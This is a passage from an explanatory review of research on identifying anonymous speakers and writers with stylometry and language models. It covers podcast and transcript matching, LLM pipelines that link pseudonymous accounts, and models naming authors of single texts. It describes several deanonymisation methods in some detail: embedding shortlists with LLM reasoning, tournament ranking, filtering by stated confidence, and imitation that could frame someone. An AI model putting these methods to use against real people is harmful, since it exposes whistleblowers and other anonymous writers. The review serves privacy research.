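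Every feature has a visible weight, so a reader can check which ones the program relies on. Without topic control, the program gives the most weight to features such as "um", "er", "mhm", "you know" and laughter. If one transcript is full of "um" and the other has none, the program is more likely to judge that they come from different speakers.

In the harder tests, words such as "friends", "family" and "computer" join the list, but a large difference in how often they occur counts as evidence for the *same* speaker. StyloSpeaker had learned from the pairs that one person always talks about two different subjects. The researchers suspected that SBERT used the same shortcut but could not confirm it. The high same-call scores are therefore weak evidence of how well either model would work in real cases, but with StyloSpeaker an expert witness could at least spot the problem before relying on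 the scores in court.

### Podcasts, videos and language models

Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, tested general-purpose language models on podcast transcripts from more than 12,500 speakers. They gave each model about 200 words by an unknown speaker and up to 20 utterances by a known one, and asked it to score from 0 to 100 whether the two were the same person. The prompt told the model to focus on style rather than topic. The models were GPT-5-mini, at a low reasoning setting, and two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.5-9B. None is close to the best models available in late 2026, so stronger models may do better.

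When the two samples came from different episodes, GPT-5-mini and Llama had equal error rates of 25% to 29%, compared with 35% for SBERT. Qwen did no better than the older programs.

Much of that success depended on which podcasts the samples came from. In one of the two collections, both samples came from the same podcast series in 81% of the same-person pairs but in none of the different-person pairs. A model could therefore classify many pairs correctly by noticing that both samples came from the same show. When Tsaprazlis and colleagues kept only pairs from different series, the error rates rose from 25% to 40% for GPT-5-mini and from 26% to 39% for Llama.

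The other collection has episodes with several speakers, so the researchers could run a test similar to Fisher's same-call test, in which same-speaker pairs came from different episodes and different-speaker pairs came from the same episode. GPT-5-mini's equal error rate was 54% and Llama's was 56%, slightly worse than guessing. Prompting a language model to focus on style doesn't stop topic from misleading it.

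Averages can hide how dangerous a model is to the people it does recognise. GPT-5-mini and Llama had almost the same equal error rate on the multi-speaker collection. But when the researchers set the threshold so that only one different-person pair in a thousand passed, GPT-5-mini accepted 12.1% of the same-person pairs and Llama only 1.1%. When one in a hundred passed, GPT-5-mini accepted 27.7% and Llama 13.3%. The researchers did not control for podcast series in these pairs, so the percentages may be too high.

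Shortening the unknown speaker's sample from 200 words to 50 raised GPT-5-mini's error rate from 28.5% to 35%. In the stricter test with different series, length made almost no difference, so the extra words probably mostly helped the model to recognise the show. Publishing only a short quotation may therefore not make a person safer.

The researchers also tested whether two speakers could be identified as having the same kind of accent, sex or age group, using labels that software had assigned from the audio. Working from the words alone, GPT-5-mini had an equal error rate of 27% when judging whether both speakers or only one had a North American accent. Its error rate was 38% for sex and close to chance for age. Even a rough guess at a speaker's background could help a searcher shorten a list of candidates. However, the accent pairs were unbalanced, and the test did not show whether the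 model could recognise particular dialects.

In *Authorship Verification of Transcribed German-Language Videos*, Halvani and Titze (2026) studied people speaking alone in German. They automatically transcribed two videos from each of 150 speakers who gave financial advice, taught mathematics or explained home repairs. They compared speakers only within the same field, and ran each test on both the original transcripts and versions with the topic words replaced by placeholders.

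Older, simpler methods outperformed neural ones. With topic words hidden, COAV, a method that works on short runs of characters, correctly judged 53 of 60 pairs of home-repair videos (88%). On the financial videos, hiding the topic words raised the accuracy of LambdaG, a grammar-based method, from 63% to 87%. No neural method exceeded 75%. In one pair, the speaker's habit of opening sentences with "So, jetzt" ("Well, now") linked the two videos.

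With 60 test pairs in each field, the 88% could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 94% in a larger test. The result is still better evidence than the Fisher scores that a person's style persists across recordings, because the topic words had been removed and there was no shortcut like SBERT's. But video presenters may be unusually consistent, since they prepare what they say and repeat it for an audience.

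StyloSpeaker scored only 62% to 72% on the German videos. It had 40 training pairs in each field instead of thousands, and Halvani and Titze had removed the filled pauses, which were among its best clues in English. A score from American telephone calls may therefore not carry over to other speech.

### From pairs to searches

Almost every test in this section uses pairs of samples, and in about half of the pairs both samples come from the same person. Someone looking for an anonymous speaker starts from worse odds. The next table shows what equal error rates from these tests would mean for a shortlist of five people, one of whom is the speaker, and for a pool of 10,000. A random guess from the shortlist would be right 20% of the time.

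| Test | Equal error rate | Share of accepted people on a shortlist of five who are right | Strangers accepted in a pool of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voices in good conditions | 1% | 96% | 100 |
| Fisher calls, no topic control, LUAR | 24% | 44% | 2,400 |
| Podcasts, different episodes, GPT-5-mini | 28.5% | 39% | 2,850 |
| Podcasts, different series, GPT-5-mini | 40% | 27% | 4,000 |

At these settings, the words in a transcript are weak evidence even on a shortlist and almost worthless in a large pool. A higher threshold helps on a shortlist. At GPT-5-mini's strictest setting, about 97% of the matches it accepted from a shortlist of five would be correct, but it would accept the real speaker only about one time in eight. In a pool of 10,000, the same setting would still produce ten wrong names. The nurse's way of speaking therefore puts her at most risk when somebody already has a few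 people in mind. In other experiments, searchers identified people from facts the interviewees had disclosed.

The Fisher results may understate or overstate how well matching works in a given case. The callers were strangers on assigned topics, speaking American English more than twenty years ago. People who choose their own topics tend to return to their own concerns, which a searcher may use as clues even though a researcher studying style would want to exclude them. But both halves of every Fisher pair are phone calls of the same kind, while a searcher may have to compare a confidential interview with a wedding speech. The matching programs in the original study are also several years old, and Aggazzotti and colleagues point out that nobody has measured how rare particular ways of speaking are in the population. Without those measurements, an expert can't calculate a reliable likelihood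 ratio for a shared habit such as saying "I mean".

Searchers are least likely to succeed when they compare speech with writing. The 2023 competition organised by Stamatatos and colleagues included such pairs, and Aggazzotti and Smith report that all the entries scored low, though the neural ones did better than the two based on stylometry. A transcript has none of the speaker's own spelling mistakes or punctuation habits to compare with an email. An employer trying to find out who wrote the Glassdoor review would therefore do better to compare it with the engineer's emails than with recordings of her in meetings.

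## Experiments that link accounts across large pools of online text

Researchers can test methods for matching writing on a far larger scale than methods for matching speech, because blogs and forums hold millions of posts with the author's account attached. For most of its history, though, stylometry dealt with a handful of candidates, as in the dispute over who wrote some of the *Federalist Papers*. The survey *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) traces concern about internet users to 2000, when Rao and Rohatgi warned that stylometry could unmask them. Their study used 68 people who had each posted at least 5,000 words.

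Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012), in *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, raised the number of candidates to 100,000. Their program described each blog post with about 1,200 numbers, such as how often the writer used capitals or particular function words, and left out words that give away the subject. They removed three posts from a blog, and the program ranked all 100,000 blogs as possible sources. Its first guess was right 20% of the time, and the right blog was in its top 20 35% of the time. The first guess was right 7.5% of the time with one anonymous post and 25% with ten. Narayanan's *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012) adds that letting the program abstain when it was unsure raised precision from 20% to over 80% and halved recall to 10%.

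Posts from one blog tend to share a mood and a format as well as a writer, so those figures overstate the method's accuracy. The researchers therefore used Google profiles that listed more than one blog to find about 2,000 pairs, each written by one person, and tried to find one blog of each pair from the other. The first guess was right about 12% of the time. Abstaining raised precision to just over 50% but again halved recall. Every author in these tests was in the pool, so a real search, where the author may be missing, would produce more wrong names.

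Later programs such as LUAR (2021), which was trained on Reddit posts, learn which features to measure, so researchers don't have to choose them by hand. However, they can also pick up subject matter, as the tests on telephone calls showed. Systems built on LLMs now link accounts better than either approach, largely because they use the personal facts that Narayanan and colleagues deliberately left out.

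### How language models link accounts

Suppose the engineer's former company wonders whether she also complains about it on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The company has her LinkedIn profile and a copy of everything tens of thousands of Hacker News users have posted. The method Lermen and colleagues published in February 2026 has four stages.

An LLM first reads each account's posts and writes a short description of the person, including details such as their job, town, schools, hobbies and opinions. In one experiment, the researchers told the model to leave out sarcasm, swearing and an analytical tone, because too many people share them. They invented an example description of a paediatric nurse in a small Canadian town who keeps pythons, brews mead and has hiked the Pacific Crest Trail. Even just posting in a forum for diabetics or for residents of one city counts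 as a disclosure.

Another model then turns each description into an embedding, which represents its meaning, so two descriptions of a nurse who keeps pythons will have similar embeddings even if they share few words. The program keeps the 15 or 100 accounts whose embeddings are closest to that of the person sought. The comparison takes little enough computation to run on a very large pool, but it is better at producing a shortlist than at picking the right account from it. In a test on Reddit accounts, the right one came first only about 60% of the time but was in the top 15 about 80% of the time.

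In the third stage, an LLM reads the shortlist and picks the best match. It can compare details, for instance to rule out a user who was still at school in 2015 as a match for an engineer with twenty years' experience. Finally, the system assigns each match a confidence level, and the searcher ignores matches below a threshold.

The method therefore relies mainly on what people say and very little on how they say it, so rewriting the engineer's posts in neutral prose would do little to hide her. It would have little to work with if someone had a very distinctive style but never mentioned anything personal, although Narayanan's program might find that person.

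Lermen and colleagues compared their results with what they call the classical method. It is not the blog program. They adapted it from a 2008 attack in which Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. Each person becomes a list of attributes, and two people's similarity is

similarity = total weight of the attributes they share / total weight of all the attributes either has

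An attribute shared by c users gets the weight 1/log(1 + c), so one shared by 10 people counts almost four times as much as one shared by 10,000.

### From LinkedIn to Hacker News

The researchers collected 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News. They used an LLM to remove names, web addresses and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts. They then searched for each profile owner's account in a pool of about 89,000 active accounts that included all the owners.

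| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Classical method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search by embedding alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search and reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| Search and reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

In the bottom row, the system correctly found about 445 of the 987 people and named only four or five wrong accounts. "Effort" is how long the model works on a problem before it answers, and it made a difference only at the strictest settings.

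Comparing 45.1% with 0.1% somewhat exaggerates the progress. The classical method suits structured data such as film ratings, and here it had to describe everyone using a fixed list of 332 attributes. It ranked the right account first for 5.1% of people, but its scores barely distinguished correct matches from incorrect ones. The rise from 4.4% to 45.1% is a better measure of what the reasoning stage adds.

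The recall figure at 99% precision is also less reliable because it depends on so few errors. In a separate analysis of pool sizes, Lermen and colleagues give a recall of 33.0% at the same precision among the same 89,000 accounts. The two analyses agree better at 90% precision (54.2% and 55.2%), so that recall figure is more dependable. The researchers could find the threshold that gave 99% precision because they knew the right answers, but the engineer's company would have to choose its threshold without knowing them.

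### Film forums

The next experiment tried to link accounts using little more than people's taste in films. The researchers took 9,781 Reddit users who had posted during 2024 in both the site's largest film forum and at least one of five smaller ones, such as those for horror and film recommendations. They treated each person's posts in the large forum as one account and their posts in the smaller forums as another. An LLM reduced each account to a list of films with estimated ratings and dates, and the system tried to match the lists that came from the same person.

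| Films mentioned in both halves | People | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2 to 4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5 to 9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |
| Everyone | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% |

Overall recall was 8.5%, much lower than in the LinkedIn result, partly because nearly half of these people had only one film in common between their two halves. An opinion about one popular film narrows the pool very little, but a combination of ten films can be nearly unique, as was the nurse's combination of dialysis ward, Easter closure and cello.

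Only one person in 40 mentioned ten or more of the same films in both accounts, and the researchers had already left out everyone with no films in common. The average film fan's two accounts are therefore harder to link than the table suggests. The experiment can't show whether the overlap itself made people with many films in common easy to find, because they probably also wrote more in both accounts.

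### Reddit histories split in time

In the third experiment, the researchers cut Reddit users' histories in two and discarded a year of comments around the cut. The result resembles someone abandoning an account and later opening a new one. They searched for the later halves of 5,000 users' histories among 10,000 candidates, half of which were decoys. The full system reached 67.3% recall at 90% precision and 38.4% at 99% precision. The classical method, which compared the forums used in each half, reached 0.4% and 0.2%.

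This is probably the source of the paper's headline claim of up to 68% recall at 90% precision, although no full-size experiment gives exactly that number. The other possible source is the LinkedIn experiment with the pool cut to 1,000 accounts, where recall was 68.3%. Recall at 90% precision was about 55% for finding someone's Hacker News account among all 89,000.

Someone looking for one particular account would not get 67.3% recall either. The system in this experiment judged its confidence by running a tournament, in which an LLM repeatedly compared two proposed matches for different people and chose the more plausible one. This method works only when someone is unmasking a large batch of people at once. Without the tournament, recall at 90% precision was 47.8%.

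The researchers also required each user to have at least three years of activity and at least 100 comments on each side of the cut, so the experiment provides little evidence about throwaway accounts opened for a single post.

### Larger pools and rarer matches

In the LinkedIn experiment, recall at 90% precision fell by about nine percentage points for every tenfold increase in pool size. Lermen and colleagues estimated this rate by fitting a straight line to recall against the logarithm of pool size, then extended the line to pool sizes they had not tested.

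| Candidates | Search and reasoning | Search alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% |
| 1 million (projected) | 45.1% | 12.1% |
| 100 million (projected) | 27.4% | 0% |

One way to check such a line is to fit it only to the smaller pools. A line fitted to the pools of 10, 100 and 1,000 accounts predicts 48% recall at 89,000 accounts, and the measured figure was 55%. The method did better than the trend over that range, so the projection to a million accounts seems reasonable.

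The projection to 100 million is much weaker. *AI Security Researchers Getting Better at Crying Wolf About Privacy*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, objects that it goes three orders of magnitude beyond the data. The post adds that crowded pools contain more people who closely resemble one another, which could make the reasoning stage fail faster than the projected line implies. The objection is fair, although the line is based on six pool sizes, not the four the post mentions. A pool of 100 million would also have to include many people who say far less about their careers than Hacker News users do. For the Reddit histories, the researchers used only three pool sizes to project about 35% recall among a million candidates, and they call that estimate coarse.

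A similar problem affects the paper's claim of about 9% recall at 90% precision when only one search in 10,000 has a match to find. The claim rests on just 5,000 unmatched searches. If none of those searches returns a name, the false-identification rate in the precision formula is zero, so the base rate cancels out and the calculated recall stays the same however rare matches become. The paper's curve flattens in this way at about 9%.

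It would take some three million searches for people who have no match, without a single error, to show that the true false-match rate is as low as the claim requires, about one in a million. If the rate were 0.06%, which 5,000 searches can't rule out, a system with 9% recall would keep its 90% precision only if at least one search in about 18 had a match. The researchers also left their strongest system out of this analysis because its tournament makes each person's result depend on the others in the batch.

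### People who were not hiding

Everyone in the LinkedIn experiment had openly linked their Hacker News account to their real name. The researchers removed the link but kept employers, universities, local businesses and the names of colleagues, on the grounds that looking these up doesn't lead straight to the account's owner. Someone who wanted to stay pseudonymous would probably have left out many of these details. flyingpenguin complains that the paper studies only people who don't defend themselves, and that nobody in the pool had planted false details.

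Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall estimate may be too high for this reason. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still carry over to other people, because a well-calibrated system should abstain when it has too little evidence. It should therefore not guess wrongly more often about an average user than about one who linked their accounts.

Even if the reply is correct, the precision doesn't carry over to cautious people. At the 99% precision setting, the system gave a wrong name for about 0.46% of the people it looked for. If that rate stays the same for cautious people but recall drops from 45% to 5%, precision falls to about 92%. At 1% recall, precision is about 69%, and it would be lower still if some of the people had no account in the pool. The engineer's company could therefore trust a match with a talkative user more than one with a cautious user, even if the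 system reported the same confidence for both.

Splitting one person's history in two avoids the self-selection, since these Reddit users had not revealed their names. But both halves come from one account on one site, and people who open a second account to say something risky may try to sound like somebody else. The researchers acknowledge this too, but argue that good results from such different designs make it unlikely that a flaw in any one of them explains the success.

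Another possible flaw is that the models were probably trained on Hacker News and Reddit, so they might partly remember a user instead of working out who they are. The researchers note that recall (the share of true matches found) improved when the models reasoned for longer, which suggests that memory is not the whole explanation. But longer reasoning could also help a model use what it remembers. The distinction makes no practical difference to someone whose posts are already in the training data.

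### Separating style from subject

A system meant to compare style can also end up using content. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, tried to link anonymous peer reviews by the same person. They collected 147,367 reviews from three years of ICLR, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews without the reviewers' names. For each review they wanted to match, a program first selected the 2,000 most similar ones. An LLM then compared these in groups of ten, kept the two likeliest from each group, and repeated the process until about 20 remained. They ran this tournament five times with different groupings so that one unlucky grouping couldn't eliminate the right review.

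Nobody outside the conference knows who wrote the reviews, so nine volunteers submitted 25 of their own and reported whether the system found any others they had written. It placed at least one in its top five for 28% of the submitted reviews and in its top 20 for 44%. Random picks would have done so for 0.03% and 0.13%.

These percentages represent 7 and 11 successes out of 25 cases, and the true top-five rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 48%. The uncertainty is greater because several cases came from the same people. The searches linked one anonymous review to another without finding a name, though a link can be a step towards one.

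The prompt told the model to look at sentence length, tone and word choice. However, conferences assign papers to reviewers who know the subject, so two reviews by the same person are often about similar work. Zhang and Zhang describe the embeddings in their first filter as stylistic, but they used a type of model built to compare the meaning of sentences. A specialist in one narrow topic could therefore pass the filter on subject matter alone.

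Their other results have the same weakness. Among 1,500 bloggers with ten posts each, the system's top 20 matches included another post by the same blogger 94% of the time, but bloggers keep writing about their own lives and hobbies. For 174 employees of the energy company Enron, with 50 emails each, the figure was 88%, but colleagues' emails also differ in the projects and people they mention. Random picks would succeed about 11% of the time in the Enron test, because any of the person's 49 other emails counted as a match.

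Experiments can reduce the influence of topic by choosing candidates who all write about the same subject. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) argues that mismatched topics and leftover metadata explain much of the success of earlier tests with broad candidate pools. Its experiment on scientific papers limited the candidates to closely related experts, and language models still found signs of authorship that human reviewers could not reliably detect. But even close colleagues favour different problems and methods, so this result does not isolate the effect of style.

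Other researchers are trying to build software that separates style from content. The system in *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026) computes one representation of a text's style and another of its content. A language model has to judge from the style representations whether two texts share an author, and from the content representations whether they make the same point. It also has to explain each answer. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) models each author as a mixture of styles, which suits people who write differently in work emails and forum posts. If such methods succeed, they would help most when content can't link two accounts, for example when the engineer's second account never mentions her work.

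A searcher would do better to use both writing style and content. Lermen and colleagues leave that combination to future work, so their results may understate what a determined searcher could already do.

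## Experiments in which a model names the author of a single text

To find the engineer's Hacker News account, her former company would need a copy of all the site's posts and comments. A language model that learned enough about her writing during training may be able to name her without searching anything. Desai and colleagues tested this in November 2026 by giving five models one text at a time, with nothing to search or compare it against, and asking who wrote it. Each model output a name (a username for Reddit comments), an explanation and a confidence level.

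The method takes no technical skill and little money. The researchers estimate that their experiments on human authors, which covered 18,677 texts, cost about $2,700, though the estimate leaves out some runs. Every model refused for under 2% of the texts.

### Why the models were probably not remembering the texts

A model that saw a text with its author's name during training could repeat the name without recognising the writing. Most of the texts in this study are peer reviews, 15,136 of them, that 3,342 people wrote for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The reviewers' names never became public, so this can't have happened with those reviews. Hal Daumé III, who co-wrote the paper and had been the conference's program co-chair, ran this part of the study himself, so his co-authors never saw the reviews. Six researchers, four of whom also co-wrote the paper, contributed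 another 398 of their own reviews.

The remaining texts have public authors and appeared online after 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. They include 1,258 Reddit comments, 1,559 reviews from journals that publish reviewers' names, 206 stories and 120 papers on language technology. The researchers removed bylines, affiliations and reviewers' names, and dropped Reddit comments that contained the username, promoted the user's own work or disclosed something sensitive.

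The dates rule out training on the new texts only for Opus 5.5. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model in the study, on 9 November, about ten days after the researchers finished collecting texts. Fable's main training data end in June, but developers keep training models after that, so the model could in principle have seen some of the new texts. Memory is still unlikely to explain much of its success, because Fable did best on the unpublished reviews, and Opus 5.5, which can't have seen the new Reddit comments, named the users behind 17% of them.

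### How often the models were right

| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% | 5.4% |
| Reviews by the six volunteers | 398 | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| Papers | 120 | 46.2% | 34.7% | 31.7% | 22.5% | 7.6% |
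| Stories | 206 | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% | 2.4% |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| Journal reviews | 1,559 | 21.4% | 15.2% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 5.7% |

The rows differ in difficulty. For a paper, naming any one co-author counted as correct. For the ICML reviews, the researchers accepted abbreviated first names and missing middle names, and requiring exact matches would lower Fable's score from 55.5% to 50.2%. The journal reviews look harder than they are because AI probably wrote about half of them, according to the detection program Pangram, and the models named the reviewer for only 1% to 4% of those. Fable named the reviewer for 39% of the rest and 78% of the reviews from the *Nature* family of journals.

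Fable named almost twice as many Reddit users as Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier. Fable ran at a high reasoning setting and Opus at a medium one. But Opus's accuracy hardly changed at the high setting in a separate test on Reddit comments, so most of the gap probably comes from the models themselves.

The researchers showed Fable the Reddit comments five times, and it gave the same username every time for only a third of them. Those answers were right 77% of the time (310 out of 404), so a searcher could get a fairly reliable set of names by asking several times and discarding any name that changed.

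Someone trying to unmask an ICML reviewer would also have a list of candidates, because the conference publishes its reviewers' names without saying who reviewed which paper. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable the 3,672 names on the 2020 list and told it to choose from them, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. Another 16% of the reviews were by people who had opted out of the list, so Fable could not have named them correctly. It was right on about nine in ten of the remaining reviews, while a random pick from the list would be right less than once in 3,000 tries.

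### Who the models recognise

The models mostly recognise people who are already familiar to them. Desai and colleagues measured familiarity by giving each model only a person's name or username and asking it to rate how familiar the name was, from 0 to 3. Fable named the right person for 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3 and for none of the reviews by people it rated 0. Opus 5.5 and Argon named the right person for around 60% of texts by writers they rated 3 and for between 1% and 4% of texts by writers they rated 0.

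This rating predicted success better than anything else the researchers could measure. On Reddit, it separated the accounts that Opus identified from those it didn't with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for how much the user had posted. Among ICML reviewers, paper and citation counts barely predicted success. A better predictor was how often a reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine-learning conference in a large public collection of training text, though the correlation was modest (0.31).

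Even so, people who post a lot are much more exposed than people who post a little:

| User's posts and comments in the same forum over a year | Comments tested | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2% | 0% |
| 1 to 50 | 569 | 13% | 7% |
| 51 to 200 | 254 | 33% | 18% |
| 201 to 500 | 223 | 54% | 29% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 69% | 36% |

The paper's headline accuracy of 69% applies to people who posted more than 500 times in a single forum in one year, or about ten times a week. These users also contributed more comments to the test, which raised overall accuracy to 31%. With each person weighted equally, Fable's accuracy was 24%, and it never named about three quarters of the 860 users.

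Fable's accuracy also varied by forum. It named the user behind 79% of comments in a forum for the programming language C++, but only 13% in one where people ask anthropologists questions. Desai and colleagues suggest that AI companies may train on more text from programming forums because it helps their models write code. Fable also identified widely read fiction writers more often. It named the author of 4% of stories by people with no profile on Goodreads, a site where readers rate books, and of all 34 stories by authors with more than 10,000 ratings there.

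If the engineer has never published under her own name, a chatbot will probably not identify her from her Glassdoor review. Her former employer would have to compare the review with her emails. If she has written a popular programming blog for ten years, the employer may be able to identify her from the review alone.

If a chatbot says it hasn't heard of someone, that is weak reassurance that it can't identify them from their writing. In one test, Opus identified 197 Reddit accounts, 31 of which it had rated unfamiliar. More than half of Argon's correct answers on Reddit were for users it had not rated as known. *Claude knows who you are* (Stevens, 2026) describes a similar case involving a blogger who considers himself a very minor internet figure. Claude Opus 4.7 told him that it didn't know who he was, then reliably identified him from his writing.

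Mills, in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, reports that the models had no chance of identifying a writer who had blogged for over ten years and published a few short stories. Two cases can't establish who is at risk, but this one and that of the blogger who was identified both fit Desai and colleagues' finding that the amount a person has published is an imperfect guide to that risk.

### Longer texts and more reasoning

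Longer texts were easier to attribute. Fable named the author of 4 out of 29 stories under 500 words and 13 out of 30 over 4,000. The comparison covers few stories, and the difference may partly reflect which writers publish long ones. In the volunteers' set, Fable named the writer of 68% of ordinary reviews but 31% of meta-reviews, which are much shorter and summarise other people's reviews.

Every Reddit comment in the study had at least 200 words, far longer than most of what people post there, so the results don't show how often a model can name the author of a two-line comment. A short text can be enough when the writer is well known. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Piper found that Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of an unpublished column. FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, whom Claude identified from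 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel. Both have written for large audiences for years.

Letting a model reason for longer mainly helps it identify people who are slightly familiar to it. The researchers tested models on 442 Reddit comments at several reasoning settings. Fable identified its most familiar users about 90% of the time at every setting. For the 19 accounts it rated a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest setting to 44% at the highest, mostly between the top two settings. Nineteen accounts are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely, but Opus and Argon showed the same pattern. For accounts unfamiliar to Fable, the highest setting raised accuracy from zero to only 8%. A searcher who pays for more computation or uses the next model could therefore name someone whom a model narrowly fails to identify today.

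### What stated confidence adds

Fable's accuracy was only 31%, but its stated confidence would help a searcher tell which answers were right. On the public texts, Fable gave a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of these were correct. A searcher who kept only those answers would have the right name for about 22% of the texts and a wrong name for about 3%, and would lose only a fifth of Fable's correct answers. Fable named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more in just 0.3% of its answers.

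The number 25% has no special meaning here, because Fable understates its confidence. Its average was 17%, while its accuracy on the same texts was 27%. Other models need other thresholds:

| Model | Share of answers with confidence of 25% or more | Share of those that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 25% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 27% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 52% |
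| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 72% | 7% |

As with Lermen and colleagues' system, precision would be lower among people who are harder to recognise. If Fable recognised only a tenth as many people in some forum but still gave confident wrong names for 3% of the texts, about 40% of its confident answers would be right. Fable might well give fewer confident wrong names for people it doesn't recognise, but a searcher couldn't check this without knowing who wrote the texts.

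Models may also wrongly name some people more often than others. Given Piper's 125 words, ChatGPT named the political writer Matthew Yglesias and Gemini named the blogger Scott Alexander. Mills reports that an AI model attributed writing by someone else in Piper's circle to Piper. If models tend to replace obscure writers with famous ones who write like them, well-known writers risk being blamed for anonymous posts by their less famous readers.

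### Subject matter or style

A model might name an author based only on who works on the subject. Desai and colleagues tested this with 34 recent papers that Pangram had classified as human-written. They gave Opus 5.5 five keywords describing each paper and asked for two researchers who work on the problem, one senior and one early in their career. At least one of the two was a co-author for 12% of the papers. With the title and abstract, this rose to 53%. When they gave the model the full text and asked who wrote it, it named a co-author for 76%.

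The broad topic is therefore not enough to identify an author, but an abstract, which consists mainly of ideas, already reveals a lot about who wrote it. The further gain from the full text may not come from style, because a full paper also contains the authors' methods, examples and citations. The difference between 53% and 76% is only eight papers.

Peer reviews are a better test of whether the model relies on topic, because the reviewer didn't choose the paper's subject. Opus named the reviewer 2% of the time when given only the title and abstract of the paper under review, and 28% of the time when given the review itself. Almost all of its success therefore depended on something the reviewer wrote, although that could be a favourite objection as easily as a turn of phrase.

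Some reviewers reveal who they are by citing their own work. Of the 1,559 journal reviews, 106 contained such a citation, and Fable named the reviewer for 80% of these, compared with 17% of the others. About three quarters of its correct answers still came from reviews without a self-citation, because there were so many more of them.

The reasons the models gave also suggest that content helps them identify authors. In the ICML test, Fable was right more often when its explanation mentioned technical reasoning or earlier research, and wrong more often when the explanation focused on the standard layout of a review. In another case, Fable correctly named a reviewer for the journal *Nature Sustainability*, with 27% confidence. The reviewer had mentioned being "primarily a wellbeing researcher", taken a specialist's view of whether economic growth makes people happier, and used British spelling.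 The remark about wellbeing narrowed the field in the same way as the nurse's remark about the dialysis ward. However, a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from the tests that changed what the model could read.

*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* tested models on subject matter alone, giving them a paper's title and abstract and five possible authors. The best model, which dates from 2024, picked the right author 42% of the time, about twice the 20% expected from random guessing. The paper reports this as a nearly fourfold improvement over twenty graduate researchers, who were right 11% of the time, but they are a poor baseline because they did worse than chance.

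Even that advantage depended on how similar the candidates were. When the other four came from unrelated fields, the model's shortlists averaged 1.8 names and included the author 84% of the time. When they came from the set of specialists with the most similar work, its shortlists averaged 2.8 names and included the author 51% of the time, compared with 56% for a random shortlist of that size. The model seems to have relied mostly on knowing what each person works on, which stopped helping when all the candidates worked on the same thing.

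### Imitating recognised writers

A model that can recognise a person's writing can sometimes also imitate it. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and the name of a forum for each, but no samples of the users' writing, and asked it to write two comments in each user's style. They then asked Opus, without any hint, who had written each imitation.

| Opus's relation to the account | Accounts | Accounts it named from at least one imitation |
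|---|---|---|
| Familiar, and identified from real comments | 166 | 74 (45%) |
| Familiar, but not identified | 219 | 9 (4%) |
| Identified, but not familiar | 31 | 5 (16%) |
| Neither | 149 | 0 |

Opus was judging its own imitations, which may contain cues that only Opus associates with those users, so the test doesn't show that a person who knows the user would be fooled. The same method could still be used to frame somebody. A malicious colleague could have a model write an insulting review in the style of a known blogger, and an employer who asked the same model to name the author might get the blogger's name. As with cloned voices, a strong match may point to a person who never produced the text, and the people most likely to be correctly named are also the easiest to imitate.

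### How far the results apply to other anonymous writers

Few people who need anonymity resemble the people in these tests. ICML reviewers publish research in machine learning, a subject that AI companies have good reason to include in their training data. Desai and colleagues asked Claude to choose Reddit forums where people write long comments, which favours committed users. Among the six volunteers, Opus identified 66% of the ordinary reviews by the two most senior researchers and 23% of those by the other four. A first-time whistleblower may have published nothing, unlike even the low-profile people in the study.

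The Reddit users were not trying to hide, so their comments, like the Reddit histories in Lermen and colleagues' experiments, are weak evidence of how well a model could identify people who open a new account to write something risky. A correct answer in this test was only a username, which a searcher would still have to connect to a real person.

The ICML reviews are stronger evidence, because the reviewers wrote them anonymously. They had presumably published mostly research papers under their own names, so Fable seems to have recognised them across two kinds of writing. This matters for anonymous writers whose public work looks nothing like their unsigned text. But a researcher's reviews and papers share technical subjects, unlike a whistleblower's letter and cookery blog.

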